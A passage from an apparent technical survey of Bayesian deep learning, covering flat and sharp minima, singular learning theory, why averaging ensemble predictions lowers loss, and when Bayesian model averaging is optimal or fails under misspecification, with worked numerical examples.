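The left side is the mode's contribution to the evidence, p(D), which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. On the right, p(D|ŵ) measures how well the best network fits the data, and the rest is the Occam factor. Suppose the prior for one weight is uniform over a range of width r and the posterior has standard deviation σ. The Occam factor is then σ√(2π)/r, roughly the share of the prior range that is still plausible after seeing the data. If r = 10, the factor is 0.025 for σ = 0.1 and 0.0025 for σ = 0.01. If the weights are independent, their factors multiply, so small differences in width across many weights can produce very large differences in probability.

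A wide peak can therefore easily hold more probability than a taller, narrower one. If one Gaussian peak over ten weights is ten times as high as another but half as wide in every direction, it covers a volume 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times smaller and holds only about a hundredth as much probability. The MAP solution is at the top of the higher peak, but the Bayesian model average comes almost entirely from the lower one.

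A region with more probability has more influence on the average, but a network from that region does not necessarily predict better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the claim that flat minima generalise better from the claim that gradient descent tends to find minima with large volumes. People often treat these as one claim when discussing flatness, but both must be true for flatness to explain why ordinary training works.

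### Large and small batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on flatness in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks on images and speech, computing each step from either a small batch of 256 examples or a large batch containing a tenth of the training data. Small batches gave higher test accuracy for every network, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. A deep network trained on CIFAR-100 with small batches reached 99.1% accuracy on the training data and 63.1% on the test data. With large batches it reached 99.6% and 57.8%, so a worse fit to the training data could not explain the lower test accuracy.

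To measure sharpness, the researchers searched a small box around each solution for the point with the highest training loss, letting each weight w move by up to 0.001(|w| + 1). If f is the training loss, the sharpness is

100 × (highest f in the box − f at the solution) / (1 + f at the solution)

For the CIFAR-100 network, the sharpness was 13 with small batches and 422 with large ones. Across the six networks, large-batch solutions were roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp as small-batch ones, but they were sharp in only a few directions, perhaps 5% of the space. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch steps pushes training out of narrow basins, while large-batch steps are too accurate to do this.

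The number of updates is an obvious confounder, because a run with large batches makes far fewer updates in the same number of passes through the data. The follow-up *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) examined this gap, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports evidence that it comes from too few updates and disappears when their number is adjusted. The extra updates might also lead to flatter minima, so flatness could still be part of the explanation. The original comparison changed the batch size, the number of updates and the sharpness together, so it does not show which of them affected test accuracy.

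### Rescaling the weights changes the sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a more basic objection, which is that rescaling ReLU weights so that the network's function stays the same still changes the curvature of the loss.

A network with one hidden unit shows that minima of different sharpness can generalise identically. Suppose its output is v × max(0, wx) and it is trained on a single example, x = 1 with the answer 1. For positive w, the squared error is (vw − 1)², which is zero wherever vw = 1. Sharpness here means the greatest curvature of the error, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It is 4 at w = 1 and v = 1, but about 200 at w = 10 and v = 0.1, where a change of 0.01 in v moves the output by 0.1 instead of 0.01. The second minimum is therefore about 50 times as sharp as the first, but they generalise identically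 because they compute the same function.

Dinh and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with some curvature has an arbitrarily sharp equivalent that computes the same function. They also showed that the connected region of nearly constant loss around every such minimum has infinite volume, so all these minima are equally flat when flatness is measured by volume.

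The objection rules out raw curvature as an explanation of generalisation but does not apply to posterior mass. A Gaussian prior gives the infinite region a finite probability. It also gives a higher density to w = 1 and v = 1, where the sum of squared weights is 2, than to w = 10 and v = 0.1, where the sum is about 100. More generally, changing the units or coordinates of the weights changes the height of a posterior peak but not the probability of the region around it, if the prior changes to match.

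Other researchers replied with measures of sharpness that rescaling does not affect. The results have been mixed:

- *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several such measures on image and language models. They did not correlate well with generalisation and instead tracked training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper minima did better on shifted data.
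- Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and yet algorithms designed to reduce sharpness can still find good ones.
- *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure and reports a strong correlation with generalisation.
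- *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that flatter is not always better.

Among the BERT models that Juneja and colleagues compared, a model's sharpness also predicted its performance on the diagnostic sentences much less well than its basin did. Wen and colleagues showed that training methods that seek flat minima can work for other reasons, which weakens their success as evidence that flatness improves generalisation. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews the theoretical guarantees and finds that they either cover only a few special settings or are still sensitive to rescaling. Flatness is associated with good generalisation in many ordinary experiments, but nobody has found a measure of it that reliably picks the better of two trained networks.

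### Singular learning theory

The one-unit network also reveals a problem with the Laplace approximation. The network's loss is zero all along the curve vw = 1, so the data provide no curvature along it. The data's part of the Hessian therefore has a zero eigenvalue, and with a flat prior the formula for the Occam factor divides by zero. Statisticians call a model singular if different weights can give the same function or if the curvature vanishes in this way. Nearly all neural networks are singular. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to find out how Bayesian learning behaves in such models.

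The theory replaces curvature with the learning coefficient λ, which measures how much room there is near a minimum. The volume of nearby weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks. For a bowl such as a² + b², these weights form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, half the number of weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the loss a²b² on a square with sides of length 2, which is zero along both axes. The area is then 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ is only ½. At ε = 0.0001, the area is 0.0003 for the bowl and 0.22 for the cross-shaped valley, about 700 times as much. Rescaling the weights does not change λ, so the objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to it.

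This exponent determines how much posterior probability a mode holds. With n training examples, the likelihood falls substantially once the average loss per example exceeds the minimum by more than about 1/n. The mode's probability therefore comes mostly from weights within that margin, which occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm of the mode's share of the evidence gives its free energy, F:

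F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average training loss per example at the mode. The approximation leaves out a much smaller term in log log n and terms that do not grow with n. A mode's probability is proportional to e^(−F), so modes with lower free energy are more probable. In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, λ equals d/2, which agrees with the Laplace approximation, but λ can be much smaller in a singular model.

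Suppose a network trained on 50,000 examples has two modes, and λ is larger by 10 at mode B than at mode A. Since log 50,000 is about 10.8, B's penalty is larger by about 108. For B to have as much probability as A, its training loss must be lower by 108/50,000, or about 0.0022 nats per example (a nat is the unit of negative log-likelihood when the logarithm is natural). If the two modes have the same training loss, A has about 10⁴⁷ times as much probability as B. The terms left out of the formula would change these figures but are unlikely to reverse a ratio that large.

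Which solution has more of the posterior probability depends on the amount of data. If B fits better by 0.01 nats per example, A has more up to about 9,100 examples, and B has more beyond that. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes Bayesian learning as this kind of selection between distinct regions of the weights as the dataset grows. *Patterning* (2026) notes that when the losses are equal, the solution the posterior favours depends on λ.

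The learning coefficient also governs how well the Bayesian average predicts. The average's expected generalisation error is its expected NLL above the lowest possible, and it equals the expected rise in free energy when one more example is added. The λ log n term rises by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n, which is the result stated in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020). For an ordinary model that can represent the true distribution, the error is about d/(2n) instead. At n = 50,000, the same difference of 10 in λ changes the expected error by only about 0.0002 nats per new example, so a mode can dominate the posterior while predicting only slightly better.

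Watanabe also compared Bayesian averaging with maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the training data most probable. According to *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), the maximum-likelihood weights of a singular model often diverge, and when they don't, the generalisation error is very large. Bayesian averaging makes the error smaller. It therefore predicts better than this extreme kind of single solution, but the result does not show how much it would improve on networks trained with weight decay and early stopping, which do not maximise the likelihood.

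The theory also differs from practice because gradient descent does not choose basins in proportion to their posterior probability. Researchers dispute whether even HMC weighs separate regions correctly. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that the link between λ and generalisation is proved for Bayesian prediction but unknown outside it.

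### What a validation set can add

Training loss doesn't show which minimum is best, so practitioners usually compare networks on a validation set, a group of examples held back for this purpose. This works well when the networks really differ in quality. After only four passes through the data, Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated true standard deviation of 0.52 points. Fine-tuning the large version of BERT on a small dataset was also unstable, with a true standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so it made sense to train several copies and keep the best. A validation set would also identify the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments that never learned the multiple-choice format.

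Choosing the network with the best validation score helps much less when the candidates are fully trained networks of the same design. The true standard deviation among Jordan's networks is 0.033 points, so choosing the best of ten would gain only about 0.05 points over the average, even with an unlimited validation set. On a real validation set, the differences between their scores would mostly be due to chance.

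Ordinary validation data also can't show which network will predict best when the data shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that across many models, accuracy on ordinary data often tracks accuracy on shifted data, though with clear exceptions. That helps in choosing between designs, but D'Amour and colleagues found almost no such relationship among copies of one design tested on corrupted images. Validation examples from the shifted setting can help if someone knows in advance what the shift will be and can collect them.

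A validation score also summarises performance over many examples, so it can't show which of two models is right when they disagree on a particular example. Two copies of ResNet-50 with the same score still disagree on about one ImageNet photograph in six, and choosing one copy means accepting its answer on all of those photographs.

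## Why does averaging predictions lower the loss?

When two networks disagree, averaging their predictions gives an answer in between. The average tends to have a lower loss because the usual loss functions penalize bad predictions heavily, so improving a bad prediction lowers the loss more than worsening a good one by the same amount raises it.

Suppose networks P and Q classify photographs as cat or dog. On one photograph, P gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and Q gives it 0.3. On another, P gives 0.3 and Q gives 0.9. The table compares the mean of the two networks' scores with the scores from two ways of averaging their predictions.

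| | Mean of P and Q | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| NLL | 0.655 | 0.511 | 0.412 |
| Brier score | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% | 100% |

### Jensen's inequality

Raising a probability from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the NLL by 0.693, while lowering one from 0.9 to 0.6 raises it by only 0.405. Half the difference is 0.144, which is the gain from averaging the probabilities. This happens because −ln p is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of members. If member m gives the true class probability pₘ, then

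−ln[(1/M) Σ pₘ] ≤ (1/M) Σ (−ln pₘ)

The two sides are equal only if all the members give the true class the same probability. The inequality holds for every input and any set of networks, good or bad. Training a single network is in effect picking a member at random, so the right side is also the expected NLL of a single network.

In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) write the gain as the logarithm of a ratio, the arithmetic mean of the true-class probabilities divided by their geometric mean. For P and Q this is ln(0.6/0.52) = 0.144. The gain depends on which class is true. If the photographs had shown the other animal, the networks would have assigned probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 to the true class, and the gain from the same disagreement would have been 0.413.

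### For the Brier score, the gain is the variance

The Brier score allows an exact statement that does not involve the true class. Let y be 1 for the true class and 0 for any other, and let p̄ be the members' average probability for a class. We can write pₘ − y as (pₘ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), square it and average over the members. The cross term disappears because the deviations pₘ − p̄ add up to zero, which leaves

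(1/M) Σ (pₘ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

Adding this up over the classes gives

Brier score of the average = mean Brier score of the members − variance of the members

For P and Q, each probability is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance is 0.09 for each of the two classes and 0.18 in total. The Brier score falls from 0.50 to 0.32. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) gives the same identity, but its printed formula has the sign of the difference reversed.

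Because the variance does not depend on y, we can calculate the gain on new data without knowing the right answers. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, used this in forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from simulated climate data. Their networks' predictions differed more from one another on simulations of a warmer future than on the climate the networks were trained on, so averaging helped more on the warmer simulations.

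A large gain from averaging does not guarantee a good ensemble, because the mean score of the members matters too. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small networks with 20 hidden units and ensembles of larger networks with 100 on handwritten digits. The small networks differed more from each other and gained more from averaging, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower loss because its members were individually better.

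### Averaging logits

Averaging logits and then converting the result into probabilities is the same as taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescaling so that they add up to 1. Let G_c be the geometric mean for class c, and let Z be the sum of these means over all the classes. The ensemble gives the true class, y, a probability of G_y/Z, so its NLL is

−ln(G_y/Z) = (1/M) Σ (−ln pₘ) − (−ln Z)

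The first term on the right is the members' mean NLL, so the gain is −ln Z. The gain can't be negative, because Z is at most 1. Z is the sum of the geometric means over the classes, each geometric mean is no larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the arithmetic means add up to 1. For P and Q, the geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.520 and √(0.1 × 0.7) = 0.265. Their sum is Z = 0.784, so the gain is −ln 0.784 = 0.243, whichever class is true.

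Averaging logits did better in this example because it gave a more confident prediction, 0.66 instead of 0.60, and the prediction was correct. If the other class had been true, averaging logits would have given an NLL of 1.09, compared with 0.92 for averaging probabilities. Therefore, which rule works better depends on the data.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, studied a family of rules for combining predictions. Each rule raises the members' probabilities to a power r, averages them, takes the r-th root and rescales the results to add up to 1. Setting r = 1 averages probabilities, and letting r approach 0 averages logits. They proved that every rule with r from 0 to 1 has an NLL no higher than the members' mean on every input, and that rules outside this range can have a higher one. As r grows very large, the rule approaches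 taking the maximum probability for each class. If two members give three classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.03, 0.07) and (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), the maxima add up to 1.04, so rescaling lowers the probability of the first class to 0.865, although both members gave it 0.9.

In tests with ensembles of ten networks, the best r was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for photographs of skin lesions, 0.6 to 1 for film reviews and 1.4 for CIFAR-100. Neither standard rule was best on every dataset. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found a clearer preference when the networks differed more because they were trained on different types of input. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging probabilities came closer to that accuracy when the networks were calibrated first, which suggests that differences in their confidence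 explain part of the gap.

### The best member can still win

All these guarantees compare the average with the mean of the members' scores. On the first photograph alone, P has an NLL of 0.105 and the averaged probabilities have an NLL of 0.511, so anyone who knew that P was right would do better using P. Over both photographs, the average has a lower NLL than either P or Q, because each of them is badly wrong on one photograph.

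The Brier identity implies that the average beats every member exactly when the variance is larger than the gap between the members' mean score and the best member's score. If three networks score 0.20, 0.22 and 0.30, their mean is 0.24, so the average beats the best network only if the variance is above 0.04. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) states this condition for squared error and gives a version for the NLL. The NLL version is only sufficient, so an ensemble that fails it may still beat its best member.

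How much worse the other members can be depends on the correlation of their errors, ρ, which is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. Take two models that predict a quantity, with errors that are zero on average. If their mean squared errors are a for the better model and b for the worse one, the mean squared error of the average is

¼(a + b + 2ρ√(ab))

Suppose two models have mean squared errors a and b, where a is the smaller. If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging their predictions equally gives an error below a as long as b is less than 3a. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, b must be less than 1.70a, and at ρ = 0.9 it must be less than 1.11a. Averaging a strong model with a much weaker one that makes similar mistakes is therefore usually a bad idea.

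Deep ensembles mostly avoid this problem because their members are about equally good, as Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks were. Even modest disagreement between members should then be enough for the average to beat them all. McAfee and Barnes report that their ensembles beat every member, and say this is usual for deep ensembles.

### Why each new member helps less

Suppose M members have errors with the same mean squared size, σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. Squaring the average error gives M terms of size σ² and M(M − 1) cross terms of size ρσ², all divided by M². The mean squared error of the ensemble is therefore

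σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

The table shows the result for σ² = 1.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Adding members shrinks only the second part, (1 − ρ)/M. For networks of one design trained on the same data, ρσ² is the error that all the runs share, for example because the training set is too small or misleading. The rest varies from run to run and can cancel out. Adding the Mth member lowers the error by (1 − ρ)σ²/(M(M − 1)), so the second member lowers it by half of (1 − ρ)σ² and the tenth by only a ninetieth. Whatever the correlation, five members achieve 80% of the largest possible reduction and ten achieve 90%.

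McAfee and Barnes's experiments fit this pattern. They trained ensembles of 100 networks, and neither accuracy nor the quality of the probabilities improved noticeably beyond about 10 to 20 members.

*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) shows that for any convex loss, including the NLL and the Brier score, adding a member never raises the expected loss if the members are interchangeable. Members are interchangeable if their order carries no information, as with networks that differ only in their random seeds. The proof leaves out one member at a time from an ensemble of M, which gives M smaller ensembles. The full ensemble's prediction is the average of theirs so, again by Jensen's inequality, its loss is at most their mean loss.

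The condition matters because adding a duplicate can increase the error. If two members have independent and equally large errors, averaging their predictions halves the squared error, from 1 to 0.50 when σ² = 1. Adding a copy of the first member raises it to 0.56, because the average then counts that member's errors twice.

### Accuracy has no such guarantee

Accuracy jumps when a probability crosses a threshold, so it is not convex. Suppose three members give the true one of two classes the probabilities 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of the three predict the right class, but the average of all three is 0.40, which predicts the wrong one. The NLL still improves, from a mean of 1.17 to 0.92, because the average gives the true class a higher probability than the third member does.

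A majority vote would have been right here, but voting can also lower accuracy. If each network independently has a 60% chance of labelling an image correctly, a vote of five is right 68% of the time, and adding more networks raises that further. If the chance is only 40%, a vote of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more networks lowers that further. Mattei and Garreau saw both effects when they used an ensemble to tell melanomas from harmless skin growths. As they added networks, accuracy rose on images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on those it would get wrong. Overall accuracy showed no clear trend, while the NLL fell steadily on both groups.

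Averaging therefore improves accuracy only if the images on which voting helps outweigh those on which it hurts. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, turned this into a condition called competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on a random test example. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to ½,

P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

Theisen and colleagues proved that the majority vote of a competent ensemble makes no more errors than its members do on average. Competence requires, among other things, that examples on which at least 30% but less than half of the members are wrong be at least as common as those on which 50% to 70% are wrong.

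Without competence, the vote can make up to twice as many errors as the average classifier. For example, if 49 of 100 classifiers are perfect and the other 51 are wrong on the same 10% of examples, their mean error is 5.1%, but the vote's error is 10%. Such cases seem to be rare, since competence held in nearly all the experiments, including tests on corrupted images. The exceptions were two of seven language tasks for fine-tuned BERT models, where the violations were small and may have been noise from small test sets. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) notes that tied votes can also break the condition in a finite ensemble, and offers a weaker version that avoids this problem.

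### Disagreement relative to error

Competence rules out harm but does not determine how much a vote helps. For this, Theisen and colleagues compare the members' mean error rate, e, with their disagreement rate, d, which is how often two randomly drawn members give different labels. If v is the error rate of the vote and there are C classes, a competent ensemble satisfies

d/e ≥ (e − v)/e ≥ [2(C − 1)/C] × (d/e) − (3C − 4)/C

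The middle term is the share of the error that voting removes. If the members are wrong on 10% of examples and disagree on 5%, voting can remove at most half of the errors. If they instead disagree on 15% and there are only two classes, voting must remove at least half.

But the bounds are often loose. With ten classes, the lower bound is above zero only if d is more than 1.44 times e. The ResNet-50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues were wrong on about 24% of ImageNet images and disagreed on 16%, so d/e was 0.66, and the bounds allow anything from no gain to the removal of two thirds of the errors. In experiments, d/e was more informative than the bounds. The share of errors removed rose almost linearly with d/e in six of eight settings, with correlations of at least 0.96, although the slope varied between types of model.

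The ratio fell when networks fitted their training data perfectly. Theisen and colleagues trained many ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying their width and the batch size. Voting removed a clearly smaller share of the errors when every member had zero training error, and only these ensembles had a ratio below 1. In some cases the ratio was high at the point where the networks could first fit the data perfectly, then dropped quickly beyond it. Ensembles of 25 BERT models, which are very large for the small datasets used to fine-tune them, also had ratios below 1 and small gains.

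Networks sampled with HMC, which did not fit the training data perfectly, had ratios above 1 and gained more from averaging. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, did too. A tree stops growing once it classifies its training examples correctly, so unlike a neural network, it can't go far beyond a perfect fit.

This matters for deep ensembles because large networks often fit their training data perfectly. However, the finding is about the share of classification errors that a majority vote removes, and removing a small share can still be useful. It also does not cover the NLL, which can improve considerably without changing the predicted labels if averaging makes wrong answers less confident.

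### When the loss is not what matters

Another limit of the guarantee is that the improvement can be small, as it was in a test on image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates how to change the noisy image to make it more like real ones. Its training loss is a squared error, so averaging several networks' estimates should lower the loss. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that averaging five networks trained on CIFAR-10 lowered the loss only from 0.0284 to 0.0280.

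Averaging did not reliably improve the images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower FID is better. On CIFAR-10, averaging made the FID slightly worse, from a mean of 4.79 for single networks to 4.98, and the best single network had 4.65. With four networks trained on photographs of faces, averaging improved the FID from a mean of 24.20 to 23.44, but the best single network had 21.7. Networks that had trained for less time gained more from averaging, and averaging the strongest networks worsened the FID.

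Jensen's inequality applies to the error of each averaged estimate, but the FID depends on the whole set of finished images, each made over many steps. A small improvement at each step may not produce a better set. Razafindralambo and colleagues also tried using one randomly chosen network for all the steps of each image, which mixes the networks' finished images instead of averaging their estimates. The resulting FID was 20.36 on faces, better than the best single network, but 4.93 on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the single networks' mean FID.

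## Does Bayesian theory say that the average should win?

Jensen's inequality compares the loss of the averaged prediction with the mean loss of its members, so one member may still do better than the average. Bayesian theory offers a stronger guarantee. Under certain assumptions, the BMA has a lower expected NLL than any other prediction made from the same data, including that of the best single network anyone could pick from those data.

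### The optimality proof

Suppose the true weights w* are drawn from the prior p(w), and the network with those weights generates the labels, both in the training data D and for a new input x. A forecaster who knows D and x but not w* has to average over every possible w*, weighting each by its posterior probability. The resulting probability that the new label is y, p(y|x,D), is the BMA.

Let q(y) be any other forecast based on D and x. Its expected NLL minus that of the BMA is

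Σ p(y|x,D) [−ln q(y)] − Σ p(y|x,D) [−ln p(y|x,D)] = Σ p(y|x,D) ln [p(y|x,D)/q(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers y. The right side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the BMA to q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. By Jensen's inequality it is at least −ln Σ q(y) = −ln 1 = 0, and it equals zero only if the two forecasts are identical. This holds for every D and x, so it also holds on average over them.

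Aitchison proved the result in 1975, as *Variational Prediction* (2023) recounts. *Bayes Extended Estimators for Curved Exponential Families* (2019) points out that it covers every possible distribution, and that often no single setting of the weights can produce the Bayesian model average (BMA). The same argument works for the Brier score, where the excess is the squared distance between the two forecasts.

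In the toy case with the cat photograph, the MAP network (posterior probability 0.75) gave "cat" a probability of 0.9, and the other network gave it 0.5. The BMA was therefore 0.8, and the equally weighted ensemble 0.7. If we count only "cat" and "not cat", the MAP solution's expected NLL is 0.044 higher than the BMA's, and the ensemble's is 0.026 higher than the BMA's.

The guarantee holds on average over the possible truths. In this example, the MAP network is the true one three times in four, and it then beats the BMA by 0.037. Otherwise it loses by 0.288, because its predictions are much too confident. The MAP network therefore usually does slightly better than the BMA, but does worse on average.

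### When the gap is small

The gap can shrink quickly as data accumulate. Take measurements that vary around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1. After n measurements, with a flat prior, the MAP forecast for the next one is a Gaussian centred on the sample mean, with a variance of 1. The BMA has the same centre but a variance of 1 + 1/n, because it allows for uncertainty about the true mean.

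After n measurements, the expected KL divergence from the true distribution is 1/(2n) for the MAP forecast and ½ ln(1 + 1/n) for the BMA. These are 0.500 and 0.347 after one measurement, and 0.0500 and 0.0477 after ten. After 100, the difference is only 0.000025. In this case the BMA has the lower expected divergence whatever the true mean is, a result that *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* also credits to Aitchison.

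*Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) gives p/(2n) as the leading term in the expected divergence for ordinary statistical models with p parameters and n observations. This term is the same for the averaged forecast and the single-model forecast, which differ only in terms of order 1/n². The result does not cover neural networks, because they are singular and often have more weights than training examples. A large gap is therefore possible if the posterior covers networks that disagree, but the theorem does not give its size.

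### If no single network is right

The proof needs two assumptions that are hard to defend for neural networks. One is that the true weights come from the prior, although researchers usually choose a Gaussian prior for convenience. The other is that some setting of the weights gives exactly the right probabilities. If no setting does, statisticians call the model misspecified.

Minka's note *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002, first version 2000) responded to experiments by Pedro Domingos in which Bayesian model averaging (BMA) did worse than other ways of combining models. Minka described BMA as "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads weight across hypotheses only because limited data cannot identify which one did. As data accumulate, the weight moves to the most probable hypothesis.

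In Minka's example, a point in the plane belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Each of three hypotheses assigns the points inside a different circle to the class. A majority vote is always right. As the training set grows, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) puts more weight on the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls. Minka notes that even if two hypotheses had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, BMA would eventually put all its weight on the better one.

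For a similar example with probabilities, suppose 52% of the photographs in a collection show cats, and nothing in a photograph helps to tell whether it shows one. Network High gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every photograph, and network Low gives it 0.1. The two networks have equal prior probabilities. Each cat photograph in the training data multiplies the odds in favour of High by 9, and each other photograph divides them by 9. The table shows what happens if exactly 52% of the training photographs show cats.

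| Training photographs | Posterior probability of High | BMA's probability of "cat" | BMA's expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.90 | 1.16 |

An equal mixture of High and Low has an expected NLL of 0.69, which is better than High alone (1.16) or Low alone (1.25). Yet BMA moves away from the equal mixture as the data grow. This does not contradict the proof that BMA is optimal, because neither network gives the true probability of 0.52.

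Minka's remedy is to treat the combinations as hypotheses. If High has a share a of the mixture, the probability of "cat" is 0.1 + 0.8a. We could put a prior on a, and the posterior would then settle near a = 0.525, which gives the right answer. This is still Bayesian averaging, but over a larger set of hypotheses.

Wilson and Izmailov accept Minka's distinction but think that collapsing onto one hypothesis will often be desirable for neural networks, because they can represent so many functions. Here, one flexible network could learn to output 0.52. They also argue that a deep ensemble collapses in the same way as the posterior, so it approximates BMA and does not enrich the set of hypotheses. That is true if all training runs reach the same function once there are enough data. But if High and Low both remained local minima, runs that started in Low's basin would still end at Low, and the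 ensemble would keep mixing the two.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

In *Learning under Model Misspecification*, Masegosa (2019) used PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory, to look for a better distribution to average over. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the loss on new data that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over the random draw of the training set.

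The bound applies to a distribution over weights instead of a single network. Someone first fixes a prior π without looking at the data, and may then use the data to choose any other distribution, ρ. (This ρ has nothing to do with the correlation of errors.) Let L(w) be the expected NLL of network w on new examples, let L̂(w) be its average NLL on the n training examples, and let E_ρ stand for the average over networks drawn from ρ. In the version that matters here, with probability at least 1 − ξ, every ρ satisfies

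E_ρ[L(w)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(w)] + [KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/ξ) + ψ]/n

The KL term increases the bound as ρ moves away from the prior, because a choice that depends heavily on the data is more likely to fit noise. For example, if π gives equal probability to 1,000 networks and ρ picks one of them, the KL divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. With 10,000 training examples, this adds about 0.0007 to the bound. The last term, ψ, depends on the prior and on the unknown source of the data, so we usually can't calculate the bound. But ψ is the same for every ρ, so we can still find the ρ that makes the bound smallest.

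To do so, multiply the terms that depend on ρ by n. Since nL̂(w) = −ln p(D|w), Bayes' theorem with π as the prior gives

n E_ρ[L̂(w)] + KL(ρ, π) = KL(ρ, p(w|D)) − ln p(D)

The right side is smallest when ρ is the ordinary Bayes posterior p(w|D), so the posterior is the best choice by this bound, whether or not the model is right.

However, the bound limits the mean loss of networks drawn one at a time from ρ, not the loss of their averaged prediction, which is what we want to be low. The mean loss can never be lower than the loss of the best network. As n grows, the penalty for moving away from the prior shrinks, and the posterior concentrates on the network closest to the truth. No average can improve on that network if it is exactly right, but when the model is misspecified, an average may do better, as the mixture of High and Low does.

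### Adding a term for disagreement

Masegosa used a sharper version of Jensen's inequality to bound the loss of the average itself:

expected NLL of the average ≤ E_ρ[L(w)] − V(ρ)

V(ρ) = E{ E_ρ[(p(y|x,w) − p̄(y|x))²] / (2 max_w p(y|x,w)²) }

Here p̄(y|x) is the average of p(y|x,w) over ρ, and the outer expectation is over new examples (x, y). V(ρ) is the variance of the probabilities the networks assign to the true answer, divided by twice the square of the highest probability any network assigns to it. If all the networks agree, V(ρ) is zero, which leaves the ordinary Jensen bound.

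For High and Low, the mean loss is 1.160 with all the weight on High and 1.204 with equal weights, so minimising the mean loss selects High. With equal weights, the variance is 0.4² = 0.16 and V(ρ) is 0.16/(2 × 0.9²) = 0.099. Subtracting V(ρ) from the mean loss gives a bound of 1.105, which is lower than the 1.160 for High alone. The bound is lowest with a weight of 0.61 on High, and that mixture has an actual NLL of 0.70, close to the lowest possible value of 0.69. The bound is far above the true loss, but minimising it still gives a good mixture.

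The full second-order PAC-Bayes bound replaces L and V with their values on the training data and adds the charge for leaving the prior. Apart from terms that do not depend on ρ, the quantity to minimise is

E_ρ[L̂(w)] − V̂(ρ) + KL(ρ, π)/n

The solution would be the Bayes posterior without V̂(ρ). This term leads the best ρ to keep some weight on networks that fit the data slightly worse if they make different predictions.

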